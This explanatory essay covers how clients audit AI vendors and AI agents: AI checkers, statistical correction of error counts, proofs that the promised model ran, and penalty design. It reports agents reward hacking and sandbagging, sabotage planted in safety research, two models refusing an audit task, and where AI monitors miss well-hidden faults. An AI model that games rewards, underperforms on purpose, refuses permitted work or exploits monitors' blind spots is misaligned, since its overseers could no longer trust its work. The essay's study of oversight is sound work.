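According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, AI models catch about 98% of reward hacking (cheating on a task) in agents' logs but raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The report is based on Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), in which five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged logs that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task.

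When misbehaviour is rare, a 5% false-alarm rate can make most of a checker's flags false. Suppose 2% of 10,000 logs contain reward hacking. An AI checker with that false-alarm rate and 98% sensitivity would flag 196 of the 200 bad logs and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so 71% of its flags would be false. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested can't be relied on to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

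For that second purpose, the client has to correct the raw count. In this example, the checker flags 6.9% of the logs, but the true rate is 2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true rate only if the client knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If the client assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% when it is really 4%, the corrected estimate is 0.9% instead of 2%.

The 98% may not hold for a vendor's everyday work. The logs came from METR (2025), which found its examples of reward hacking partly through suspicious scores, keyword searches and automated classification. Cheating that escaped all of these methods is missing from the test, and it is probably the hardest kind to catch. METR produced most of the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to sabotage its tasks and then removing references to the instruction from the model's reasoning. It warns that such examples are often obvious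 and that good results on them are not enough to show a checker can detect real risks.

AI checkers do much worse on well-hidden faults. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), two AI models each identified 17 of 33 planted faults at least partially. Human auditors, with several assigned to each case, together identified the same number.

Training can also give an AI checker its own version of the rarity effect. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a checker that earns a reward *C* for flagging a wrong answer, loses *F* for flagging a correct one and pays a cost *A* for every flag. If a share *w* of answers is wrong, flagging one gains the checker *wC* − (1 − *w*)*F* − *A* on average. That is positive only if

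*w* > (*F* + *A*) / (*C* + *F*)

With a reward of 10, a loss of 1 and a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 10%. Training would push the checker to stop flagging answers it rates as less than 10% likely to be wrong. As the vendor's work improves, more of the remaining errors fall below the threshold. A client that trains its own checker would have to raise the reward for catching errors as they become rarer.

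### When flags overwhelm the reviewers

Clients often have people confirm what an AI checker flags, but those people can review only a limited number of flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm. Whenever the regulator catches and sanctions a harmful practice, the firm can redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect it again. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring may only create more enforcement work, while the firm keeps redesigning and the total harm stays the same. If people must review every flag and have no spare capacity, the AI's false-alarm rate matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations.

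The claims example shows why. Suppose an AI checker reads all 10,000 claims, 100 of which are wrong, and the insurer's staff can review 200 of the flagged claims a month, chosen at random.

| AI checker's sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Claims flagged | Errors among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 585 | 31 |
| 100% | 5% | 595 | 34 |
| 90% | 1% | 189 | 90 |

If the AI flagged every error, the staff would find three more a month. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 1% would nearly triple the number they find, because they could then review every flag.

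With so few false alarms, the corrections can also pay for the checking. The AI costs 20 cents a claim, or $2,000 a month, and reviewing 189 flagged claims at $15 each costs $2,835. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the 90 wrong claims among them, they save the insurer $7,200 in ordinary errors. Re-checking a flagged claim saves $38 on average, compared with 80 cents for a random one. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the reviews alone would cost $8,775, which is more than they save.

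### Combining AI and human checks

If people check only the flagged claims, the insurer can't see what the AI missed, so it can also have them check a random share of the unflagged claims. *Prediction-powered inference* then combines the AI's many verdicts with the smaller number of human ones.

The simplest version uses a random sample of all claims, flagged or not. Each verdict counts as 1 for wrong and 0 for right:

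error rate = AI's average verdict on all claims + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) in the sample

Suppose the AI flags 189 of the 10,000 claims as wrong, or 1.89%. People check a random 500 and find 5 wrong. The AI had flagged 4 of those 5, plus 5 claims that were correct, so it overcounted by 4 in 500, or 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from 1.89% gives an estimate of 1.09%. The estimate is right on average however bad the AI is, because the random sample is used to correct the AI's count, so the insurer doesn't need to know the AI's sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

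With errors this rare, however, the simple version is less precise than ignoring the AI, because false alarms make the difference between the verdicts vary so much. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse a version that gives the AI's verdicts a weight λ:

error rate = human average in the sample + λ × (AI average on all claims − AI average in the sample)

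A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 leaves out the AI's judgments. The best weight here is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 1.04%. The AI flagged a slightly smaller share of claims in the sample than in the whole month, so the formula raises the human figure a little.

The table compares the first four methods, using Chen, Lu and colleagues' formulas, with checking every flagged claim. Each method uses 500 human re-checks. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate of 1%.

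| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with *s* and *f* measured on the 500 claims | 0.54 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple version | 0.49 |
| Human verdicts only | 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.34 |
| All 189 flagged claims and 311 random unflagged ones | 0.18 |

The last method is the most precise because people check every flagged claim and remove the false alarms, so only the AI's misses have to be estimated. It is also a form of prediction-powered inference, with inverse-probability weighting. People check only 311 of the 9,811 unflagged claims, so each error they find there counts as about 32. If they find 90 errors among the flagged claims and one among the 311, the estimated error rate is (90 + 32) / 10,000, or 1.2%.

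In most months the 311 sampled unflagged claims will contain no errors, and the estimate will be 0.9%. By the formula for a clean sample, up to 94 of all the unflagged claims could still be wrong, so the upper bound is 184 in 10,000, or 1.8%. A plain random sample of 500 claims with five errors gives an upper bound of 2.1%, which is only modestly higher, but the flagged approach also lets the insurer correct 90 wrong claims instead of five.

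All these estimates rely on the human verdicts being correct. If people miss a fifth of the errors, regardless of the AI's verdict, the estimate is a fifth too low, and the insurer has to divide by 0.8 again. Reviewers who can see the AI's verdict may also lean towards it, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this weakness in its own labelling. The insurer can avoid this by putting the 500 claims in one queue, in random order and without the AI's verdicts. About 18% of the claims in that queue would be wrong, so reviewers would also see errors far more often than in a plain random sample.

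## Checking a random share of the computation itself

When the vendor takes the shortcut of using a cheaper model, it still gets 95% of claims right, and even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong with those. The insurer can notice the shortcut only from the error rate over many claims, and only if the cheaper model is clearly worse. Telling an error rate of 1.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% risk of a mistake either way, would take roughly 5,000 re-checks.

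Overbilling leaves even less evidence. Many vendors charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or produces. Models that reason before answering produce tokens that the client pays for but never sees. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that an inflated count leaves no trace in the answer. The insurer's flat price of $2 a claim removes the incentive to inflate the count, but it doesn't stop the vendor from using a cheaper model.

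Substitution does seem to happen, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model offers from three popular resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. We can infer little about established vendors from these results, and a failed identity test suggests substitution but doesn't prove it.

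Some deviations are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

### Planted inputs and stored data

People who outsourced computing faced this problem long before language models. Suppose an organiser wants to find the one input for which a function gives a known value, and pays strangers to each try a share of the possible inputs. Nearly all of them will correctly report that they found nothing, but someone who did no work can send the same report.

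Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov's *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001) proposed planting inputs with known answers. The organiser secretly picks some inputs from a participant's share, computes their results and adds those results to the list of values to look for. The participant can't tell these results from the real target and has to return the inputs that produce them. Someone who does a share *q* of the work finds all *k* planted inputs with probability *q*ᵏ, which is the zero-error formula with skipped work in place of wrong claims. With 29 planted inputs, a participant who skips 10% of the work goes undetected 4.7% of the time. The organiser must also keep the number of planted inputs secret, or participants can stop once they have found the last one.

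Data storage has the same weakness, since a storage company can delete files that clients rarely open and sell the space again. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a client can check that the company still has a file without downloading it. The client splits the file into blocks, computes a tag for each block with a secret key, and stores the blocks and tags with the company. Later, the client picks some blocks at random, and the company has to combine those blocks and their tags into a short proof, which it can't do without the blocks.

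The longer version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, calculates that if 1% of 10,000 blocks are damaged, a challenge to 460 blocks detects the damage with more than 99% probability. The zero-error formula gives 459 for the same error rate and confidence.

A random challenge would probably miss a single lost block, so Ateniese and colleagues add redundant blocks that let the client rebuild a few lost ones. The storage company then has to damage many blocks to do any harm, and random challenges catch that. An insurer can't similarly reconstruct a wrong decision from the right ones.

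### Why repeating the run is not enough

A stored block is either intact or damaged. A language model's output is harder to check, because two honest runs can differ. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order often depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then computed from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same model, always picking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

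Engineers can remove this variation by forcing a fixed order of addition on every token, but according to *LLM-42* (2026), this gives up much of the parallel computing that makes the chips fast. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a method with less overhead that re-checks only the steps where the top tokens are nearly tied, about 15% to 19% of steps in two models. It works only for models that always choose the most likely token, and the vendor has to install it.

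A cryptographic proof of the exact computation takes too long for ordinary use. One system that Karvonen and colleagues discuss would need about 41 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model.

### What IMMACULATE asks the vendor to prove

Guo and colleagues avoid both obstacles by demanding proof for only a few random requests, and by asking how far each run strayed from the promised model instead of whether it matched exactly. An audit has four steps:

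1. Before the service starts, the vendor publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model. This ties the vendor to one model without revealing it.
2. While answering a request, the vendor's system records the *logits*, the scores from which it picks each token. It sends the client a hash of them with the answer.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. Only after receiving an answer does it identify itself and demand a proof.
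4. The vendor reruns the request on the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same token choices as the original run, and proves how far the recorded logits lie from the recomputed ones.

Forcing the two runs to make the same token choices keeps them from diverging when two tokens are nearly tied. The proof also has to show that the token choices follow from the recorded logits, and that the text and token count follow from those choices.

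The distances separate honest runs from dishonest ones quite well. When the vendor ran LLaMA3-70B as promised, with 16-bit numbers, the distance exceeded a set threshold in 0.017% of steps. That share rose to 1.7% when the vendor used 8-bit numbers, which save memory and computation, and to 11% when it substituted the much smaller LLaMA3-8B. An audit flags a request when the distance exceeds the threshold in too many of its steps.

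The hash can't by itself show that the model behind it is the advertised one. Anyone can check a public model's hash against the original, but with a secret model, the client knows only that the vendor hasn't switched models since publishing the hash.

### How many audits it takes

An audit doesn't flag every dishonest request. As with a checker that misses errors, the chance that a given audit finds dishonesty is the share of requests that are dishonest, *p*, times the share of dishonest requests that audits flag, *s*. Guo and colleagues assume 10% for *p* and a cautious 1% for *s*. The product is 0.1%, so the zero-error formula gives about 3,000 audits. The table applies the formula to the lowest and highest detection rates in their experiments.

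| Shortcut | Dishonest requests flagged | Audits needed if 10% are dishonest | Audits needed if 1% are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, lowest rate | 1.3% | 2,303 | 23,043 |
| 8-bit numbers, highest rate | 10.3% | 290 | 2,907 |
| Smaller model, lowest rate | 42% | 70 | 712 |
| Smaller model, highest rate | 99% | 29 | 302 |

These numbers assume that an audit never flags an honest request. To allow for false alarms, Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and ruling against the vendor only if four or more of that day's audits raise a flag. If each audit has a 0.1% chance of success, the auditor catches the vendor on about 35% of days and has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once in a week.

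The protection for honest vendors is less certain. Guo and colleagues estimate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, but they tested only thousands of requests and extrapolated from the shape of the distribution. Without the extrapolation, 3,000 honest requests with no false alarm would only show that the rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, an honest vendor would fail on 35% of days, as often as the dishonest one.

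### What it costs and assumes

Recording and hashing the logits slowed the vendor's service by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. If the auditor picks fewer than 1 request in 100,000, the proofs add less than 1% to the vendor's computing. The prototype produced its proofs inside a secured area of an ordinary processor, so the measured overhead depends on trusted hardware, although the abstract describes auditing "without trusted hardware". Purely mathematical proofs would require far more computing.

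To catch the vendor using 8-bit computing on a tenth of the claims, the insurer might need proofs for 2,303 of its 10,000 claims, which would take about 92 times as much computing as the whole month's work. That is hardly practical for one client alone. But the number of audits doesn't depend on the number of requests, so a single auditor can serve all of a large vendor's customers with 2,303 proofs in total. If the vendor used a much smaller model for every claim, six proofs would be enough even at the lowest detection rate.

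The scheme also needs a good deal of cooperation from the vendor, which has to publish the hash, record every request, keep the records until the audit period ends and produce proofs on demand. To set the thresholds, the vendor must also run both its normal model and the forbidden version on a set of trial questions. Guo and colleagues assume that the vendor wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. They exclude vendors that would spend extra computing to deceive.

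They also assume that the vendor can't recognise the auditor's requests. If it could, the effect would be the same as if the audit draw had leaked. The insurer could avoid this risk by demanding proofs for a random sample of its real claims, since the vendor has already sent a hash with each answer.

Trusted hardware could remove the need to sample. A special chip runs the model in a sealed area and certifies, for every request, which program and model it used. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced a busy server's output by about 3% in tests. But the vendor must own such chips, and the client must trust their manufacturer.

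### Checking the bill

The proof covers the token count, so it should also expose invented tokens. Guo and colleagues argue that a vendor that pads the count is in effect running a different model, with extra steps that do nothing. They didn't test this case.

Bills become harder to check when a request passes through several companies. An AI agent may make dozens of calls to models, with a broker choosing which provider handles each one. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that charges for one genuine receipt twice and leaves out another. Every receipt on the bill is valid and the total adds up. In the paper's system, the broker and the provider both sign a record whenever the provider accepts a call, and the auditor then matches records to receipts one to one. Providers can put off the slow proofs until an audit, which cut the delay for eight calls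 from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. The auditor still can't detect a call if nobody submits a record of it.

### Comparing outputs with a reference model

A client whose vendor won't cooperate can still compare the vendor's answers with those from a trusted copy of the promised model. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and most failed to detect a vendor that had only switched the model to 8-bit numbers. Programs trained to recognise a model by its style did no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name. Scores on standard tests barely changed. On a broad exam, LLaMA3-70B got 78.2% in full precision and 77.8% in 8-bit.

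A statistical comparison did better, with some success on two large models when every answer came from the 8-bit version. It takes many answers from the vendor and many from the reference model, and measures whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. But when Cai and colleagues had only 20% of the vendor's answers come from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the vendor about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest vendor.

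*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this kind of partial substitution. For each of 100 prompts, the client gets one answer from the vendor and 100 from the reference model. It scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks the answer's tokens by likelihood, then notes where the vendor's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If both models are the same, every position is equally likely, so the vendor's ranks should be evenly spread over the 100 prompts. The prompts come from real conversations and the client uses each only once, which makes it hard for a vendor to spot the test.

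Zhu, Ye and colleagues varied the substituted share from none to all and averaged the detection rate. For a 4-bit version of Gemma, the average was 39% with the rank test and 21% with the older comparison. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both methods averaged close to the 5% expected by chance. The rank test therefore improves detection of crude shortcuts but doesn't solve the 8-bit case. The researchers also haven't tried it against a vendor that knows how it works.

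An alarm does not necessarily mean fraud. The older comparison always flagged one apparently honest service because its answers lacked a leading space. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and always took the most likely token, no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

A client that knows the seed for the vendor's random choices can narrow the range of answers an honest vendor could give. Karvonen and colleagues replay an output on a trusted copy of the model with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match, and about 300 tokens are enough to distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly. The vendor does no extra computing. If a replay always exposed a substitution, an insurer that replayed its usual 200 claims would have a 95% chance of catching a vendor that made substitutions on 1.5% of all claims.

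All these comparisons require a trusted copy of the model, so they work only for models whose developers have published them. For the unpublished models that many vendors sell, the client needs the vendor's cooperation or has to judge the answers instead.

### The right model can still be wrong

Even if the vendor proved that it ran the promised model on all 10,000 claims, the model would still get 100 of them wrong at its normal error rate. The proof also covers only the text the model received. If the vendor's software drops half of a patient's records before passing on the claim, the vendor can still prove that it ran the promised model on the remaining half.

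The insurer therefore still needs its re-checks, but it can use the same 200 claims for both checks. An expert judges each decision, and a proof or replay tests how the vendor reached it. The insurer can set a much higher penalty for a proven substitution than for a wrong decision, because substitution is a breach of contract, while a wrong decision from the promised model may be an honest mistake.

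## Setting penalties so that sparse checks deter

The insurer re-checks only 2% of claims, so a vendor that takes a shortcut on one claim will probably get away with it. A large enough penalty can still make the shortcut unprofitable on average. The economic theory of such penalties goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. That expected gain depends on both the chance of punishment and its size.

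If the vendor cares only about its average profit, a shortcut doesn't pay when

audit rate × sensitivity × penalty ≥ gain from the shortcut

Suppose the checker can recognise the shortcut itself, for instance by replaying the computation, and does so in 80% of the re-checked claims where the vendor took it. The shortcut saves $1.20 a claim and the insurer re-checks 2% of claims, so the vendor breaks even when the penalty for each claim caught is 1.20 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $75, or 37.5 times the $2 fee. At that penalty, a vendor that took the shortcut on all 10,000 claims would save $12,000 and pay an average of $12,000 for 160 caught claims. The contract should therefore set the penalty a little above $75. The vendor must also believe that the insurer will do the re-checks.

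### When the shortcut shows only as extra errors

An insurer that judges only the decisions can penalise only wrong ones, and the shortcut produces an extra error in 4 of every 100 claims. At the same audit rate and sensitivity, taking the shortcut on one claim raises the chance of a penalty by 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.064 percentage points. The penalty for each confirmed error would have to exceed $1,875, more than 900 times the fee, to outweigh a saving of $1.20.

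The insurer can do better by pooling the month's 200 re-checks and penalising the vendor only if it confirms five or more errors. An honest vendor fails this test in about 2.3% of months and a vendor that always takes the shortcut in about 90.5%. The shortcut raises the chance of a penalty by 88.2 percentage points, so a penalty of about $13,600 for each failed month cancels out the $12,000 gain.

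Pooling works because a systematic shortcut leaves evidence in thousands of claims. Each claim is unlikely to expose the vendor, but together they add 6.4 confirmed errors to an average month's sample. This makes detection so likely that the penalty needs to be only 1.13 times the gain, compared with more than 1,500 times for a shortcut on a single claim.

The pooled penalty does not deter occasional shortcuts, however. A vendor that takes the shortcut on 15% of claims saves $1,800 a month. It fails the test in 11.6% of months instead of 2.3%, which costs it an extra $1,260 a month on average, so it still gains $540. To deter even the first few shortcuts, the insurer would have to raise the monthly penalty to about $34,600.

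| Penalty | Average monthly cost to an honest vendor | Deters a shortcut on every claim | Deters shortcuts on a few claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,875 per confirmed error | $3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $13,600 for five or more errors | $315 | Yes | No |
| $34,600 for five or more errors | $800 | Yes | Yes |

A fixed monthly penalty also gives a vendor that already expects to fail no reason for restraint, because ten confirmed errors cost it no more than five. A penalty for each error keeps rising, but an honest vendor pays it regularly and will want a higher fee in return. The insurer could raise the fee by 30 cents per claim, or $3,000 a month, which an honest vendor would on average pay back in penalties.

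### Which reports to audit

Some contracts give the vendor another way to cheat, because its pay depends on what it reports. Suppose the insurer pays $2 for a standard claim and $6 for a complex one, and the vendor classifies each claim. The vendor gains $4 by reporting a standard claim as complex and loses $4 by reporting a complex claim as standard. The insurer therefore needs to audit only the claims reported as complex.

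The economist Robert Townsend analysed a similar problem in 1979. A borrower knows how much money a project has made, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower pays a fixed amount, and the lender audits only if the borrower reports being unable to pay.

Random audits can achieve the same honesty for less money. With a $100 penalty for each false report and a perfect checker, the insurer has to audit just over 4% of the claims reported as complex to remove the $4 gain. If 1,000 claims a month really are complex, that means a little over 40 audits instead of 1,000.

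Kim Border and Joel Sobel in 1987, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in 1989, worked out what such random audits should look like. They found that it can pay to reward people whom an audit shows to be honest. The reward widens the gap between being honest and being caught, which helps when the auditor can't raise the penalty. If the insurer pays a bonus for every audited claim that looks clean, the condition becomes

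audit rate × sensitivity × (penalty + bonus) ≥ gain from the shortcut

Suppose the checker can recognise the original shortcut directly, but the contract limits the penalty to $50 a claim. A $25 bonus for each claim that passes a check would make up the rest of the $75 needed to deter the shortcut. An honest vendor would earn 200 bonuses a month, worth $5,000, and the insurer could keep the total bill at $20,000 by lowering the basic fee from $2 to $1.50 a claim.

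Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an auditor facing many applicants who may exaggerate to get a larger payment. When several outcomes are possible, they assume the worst one for the auditor. In one example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the larger payment gets 2 but pays a penalty of 4 if audited. Lying therefore earns 2 − 4*p* on average, where *p* is the audit rate, compared with 1 for telling the truth.

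Applicants do better by lying when the audit rate is below 25% and by being honest when it is above. At exactly 25%, they do equally well either way, so the auditor has to assume that they lie. The auditor's average benefit per applicant is at most 0.25 at or below that rate, but jumps to almost 1.9 just above it. An auditor that lowers the audit rate slightly to save money could lose nearly all of the audits' benefit. A client that has only estimated the vendor's gain and the checker's sensitivity should therefore keep its audit rate well above the calculated threshold.

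Das and colleagues also show that a fixed number of audits can fail to deter false reports. If the insurer sets aside 100 audits a month for claims reported as complex, it can check 10% of them in an honest month, which is more than enough. But if the vendor reports all 10,000 claims as complex, the same 100 audits cover only 1%. A false report then gains the vendor $4 but costs it only $1 on average in penalties. The insurer needs enough money for more than 400 audits, even though it will rarely use them all. Deterrence depends on the percentage of claims audited, unlike measuring an error rate, where the number of re-checks mattered much more.

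In this model, doubling the penalty lets the auditor halve the audit rate without changing how applicants behave. Under the model, the auditor should also sometimes tolerate lies, for example when nearly everyone qualifies for the highest payment and catching the few who don't would cost too much. Das and colleagues assume that every audit reveals the truth, and they leave unreliable checkers to future work.

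### Cheap checks first

A client can also use a quick, cheap test to decide which work to put through an expensive one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) analyses contracts in which the client sees a rough signal of quality, decides whether to inspect further, and pays according to what it finds. The vendor secretly chooses which model to use, and the client can reduce or withhold payment but can't fine the vendor.

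They tried this on answers to 805 prompts from three older OpenAI models. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer. They assumed that an answer better than the reference was worth $2 to the client. Under the best contract, the client paid 3 cents for each long answer without inspecting it, inspected the short answers, and paid 47 cents for each of those that beat the reference. The vendor then did best by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, and the client gained $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract without the two stages.

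In a second case study, using coding tasks, the best policy depended on the price of extra tests. When they were cheap, the client ran them on work that had passed all the initial tests. When they cost more, it ran them on work that had failed all the initial tests, and when they cost more still, it ran none. These results depend on assumed prices and payoffs, and the study didn't try the contracts on real vendors. A cheap signal can also be easy to manipulate. For example, a vendor that knows about the length rule could make its model write longer or shorter answers.

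Inspection can also use up the whole benefit of a contract. In one of Saig and colleagues' examples, good work costs the vendor $1 and is worth $2 to the client, but the client must spend $1 on an inspection to recognise it. If the client inspects every time and pays $1 for good work, it gains nothing.

Saig and colleagues prove that a client able to commit to random inspection rates can usually keep improving its contract by inspecting less often and paying more when it finds good work, so no best contract exists. For example, the client could inspect 1% of the time and pay $100 whenever it finds good work. The vendor would earn $1 on average, inspections would cost an average of 1 cent, and the client would keep 99 cents. If the client instead inspected 0.1% of the time and paid $1,000, the vendor would earn the same average and the client would keep 99.9 cents.

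### Could one check a month be enough?

Becker had found the same pattern for fines. If offenders care only about their average gain, halving the chance of punishment and doubling the fine deters them equally well and saves on policing. Society would then lose least by bringing the chance close to zero and making the fine very high. The table applies this to the insurer. Its middle column assumes that the checker can recognise the shortcut itself, and the last column assumes that the shortcut shows up only as extra errors.

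| Re-checks a month | Cost of re-checks | Penalty per recognised shortcut | Penalty per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $3,000 | $75 | $1,875 |
| 20 | $300 | $750 | $18,750 |
| 1 | $15 | $15,000 | $375,000 |

A $15,000 penalty with a single monthly re-check is not absurd if the vendor uses the wrong model on every claim and the re-check can prove it, although a replay or proof may cost more than the $15 in the table. The penalty is less than the month's bill, and an honest vendor never pays it unless the check raises a false alarm. One check is enough to expose a shortcut used on every claim. A vendor that used the shortcut on only a few claims would save about a dollar on each, with a small chance of losing $15,000. At these penalties, the average loss still equals the saving.

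The $375,000 penalty is much harder to defend. An honest vendor would have a 0.8% chance of incurring it each month, or about 9% a year, and it exceeds the $240,000 the vendor earns from the contract each year. A risk-averse vendor would charge far more to accept this penalty, or turn the contract down.

Becker recognised that people who dislike risk react more strongly to a larger fine than to a proportionate rise in the chance of paying it. People who enjoy risk react more strongly to the rise in the chance, so the case for rare checks with high penalties is weakest for them. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe, which lowers the chance of punishment further.

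Courts in England and the United States can also refuse to enforce an agreed payment far out of proportion to the loss or interest it protects. A vendor could plausibly object to paying $1,875, let alone $375,000, for an error that cost the insurer $100. The pooled penalty of $13,600 is easier to justify, because the shortcut costs the insurer about $40,000 a month in extra errors.

### What the vendor can actually lose

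A penalty deters the vendor only up to the amount the insurer can collect. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, commonly at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. In the claims example, that cap would be $240,000. With one re-check a month, the shortcut raises the chance of a confirmed error by 3.2 percentage points. Even a penalty equal to the cap would therefore cost the vendor an extra $7,680 on average, well below the $12,000 it saves by taking the shortcut.

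The vendor's assets also limit how much a penalty can deter. In 1986, Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid it. If the vendor owns only $100,000, a penalty of $375,000 deters it no more than one of $100,000. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes the choice between fines and prison among the basic questions of enforcement, but an insurer, unlike the state, can't imprison offenders who can't pay.

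The insurer therefore has to work backwards from the largest penalty it can collect. Dividing the vendor's gain by that penalty gives the smallest increase in the chance of being penalised that will deter the vendor. If the insurer can take back only the $2 fee for each claim in which it recognises the shortcut, the vendor risks an average of 3.2 cents a claim to save $1.20. The insurer would have to re-check 75% of all claims to deter the vendor, at a cost of $112,500 a month.

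Losing the contract can be a larger penalty than any fine. Suppose honest work earns the vendor a profit of $4,000 a month, and the insurer ends the contract after any month with five or more confirmed errors. A vendor that would otherwise have kept the contract for at least four more months risks losing at least $16,000, which is enough to deter the shortcut on every claim. The threat of termination doesn't work near the end of a contract, when the vendor has little future profit to lose.

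A penalty also fails to deter if the owners can close the company and return under another name. If a new company costs $2,000 to set up and can win the same contract, the owners lose only $2,000. Medicare faces a related problem with healthcare providers. LaPointe (2026) reports in *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct* that regulators gained wider powers to revoke a provider's certification, including when its parent company breaks federal rules. An insurer could likewise require vendors to disclose their owners and parent companies, and count earlier audit failures against any new company they run. Some owners would still avoid detection by putting the company in someone else's name, so a new vendor should have something to lose from its first day.

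### Honest vendors punished by chance

An honest vendor has a 2.3% chance of failing the five-error test in any month, and about a 25% chance of failing at least once in a year. If an unusually difficult set of claims pushes its error rate to 1.5%, its chance of failing that month rises to 9.5%. A single failure is therefore a poor reason to accuse a vendor of cheating, and a contract that ends automatically after one failure will eventually drive away good vendors.

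The insurer can reduce these accidental penalties by drawing another 200 claims whenever a month fails, and imposing the penalty only if the new sample also contains at least five confirmed errors. An honest vendor then pays in about 0.05% of months, compared with 82% for a vendor that always takes the shortcut. The penalty rises only slightly, to about $14,700. The extra re-checks cost about $70 a month on average, since an honest vendor rarely needs a second sample.

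But this leniency makes partial cheating more attractive. A vendor that took the shortcut on a quarter of its claims would save $3,000 a month and pay the penalty less than 5% of the time. The insurer has to choose between risking the loss of an honest vendor and tolerating moderate cheating. A penalty for each error avoids this choice, provided the fee covers the penalties the vendor expects to pay for honest errors.

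The insurer also gains whenever it confirms an error, so the vendor has reason to distrust the insurer's verdicts. An independent reviewer should settle disputed claims. Otherwise even a vendor that does everything right may expect to pay, which weakens its incentive to avoid the shortcut.

### Deposits and withheld payment

The simplest way to make a penalty collectable is to audit before paying. If the insurer finishes the re-checks before paying the month's $20,000 bill, it can deduct the $13,600 penalty without suing. To collect the $34,600 penalty that deters partial shortcuts, it would have to hold back nearly two months' fees. Deloitte repaid the Australian government the last instalment of its fee, which had a similar effect, but the government first had to get the money back.

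Withholding payment also ensures that a best contract exists. Saig and colleagues found that random inspection can otherwise be improved endlessly, because the client can promise enormous bonuses that it will almost never have to pay. If an inspection can only lower the vendor's pay, the most the vendor can lose is the payment due without an inspection. They prove that a best contract exists in this case, and also when the client can't commit to an inspection rate. In both cases, random inspection can still be cheaper than a fixed rule, but it can't deter any shortcut that a fixed rule couldn't.

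A deposit serves the same purpose when the monthly fee is too small or the vendor is new. The vendor pays $34,600 to a third party, which returns it at the end of the contract if the vendor has incurred no penalties. If the vendor could have earned 10% a year on the money, the deposit costs it about $290 a month, or 3 cents a claim. This is cheap compared with the audits, but even an honest vendor may be unable to raise the money if it is small. A deposit also discourages owners from reopening under a new name, because each new company needs another one.

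The deposit or withheld payment must cover everything the vendor could save before the insurer is likely to notice a problem. A vendor that can use the shortcut for three months before the first audit saves $36,000, and a deposit of $34,600 would not even recover that.

### Charging for the errors nobody checked

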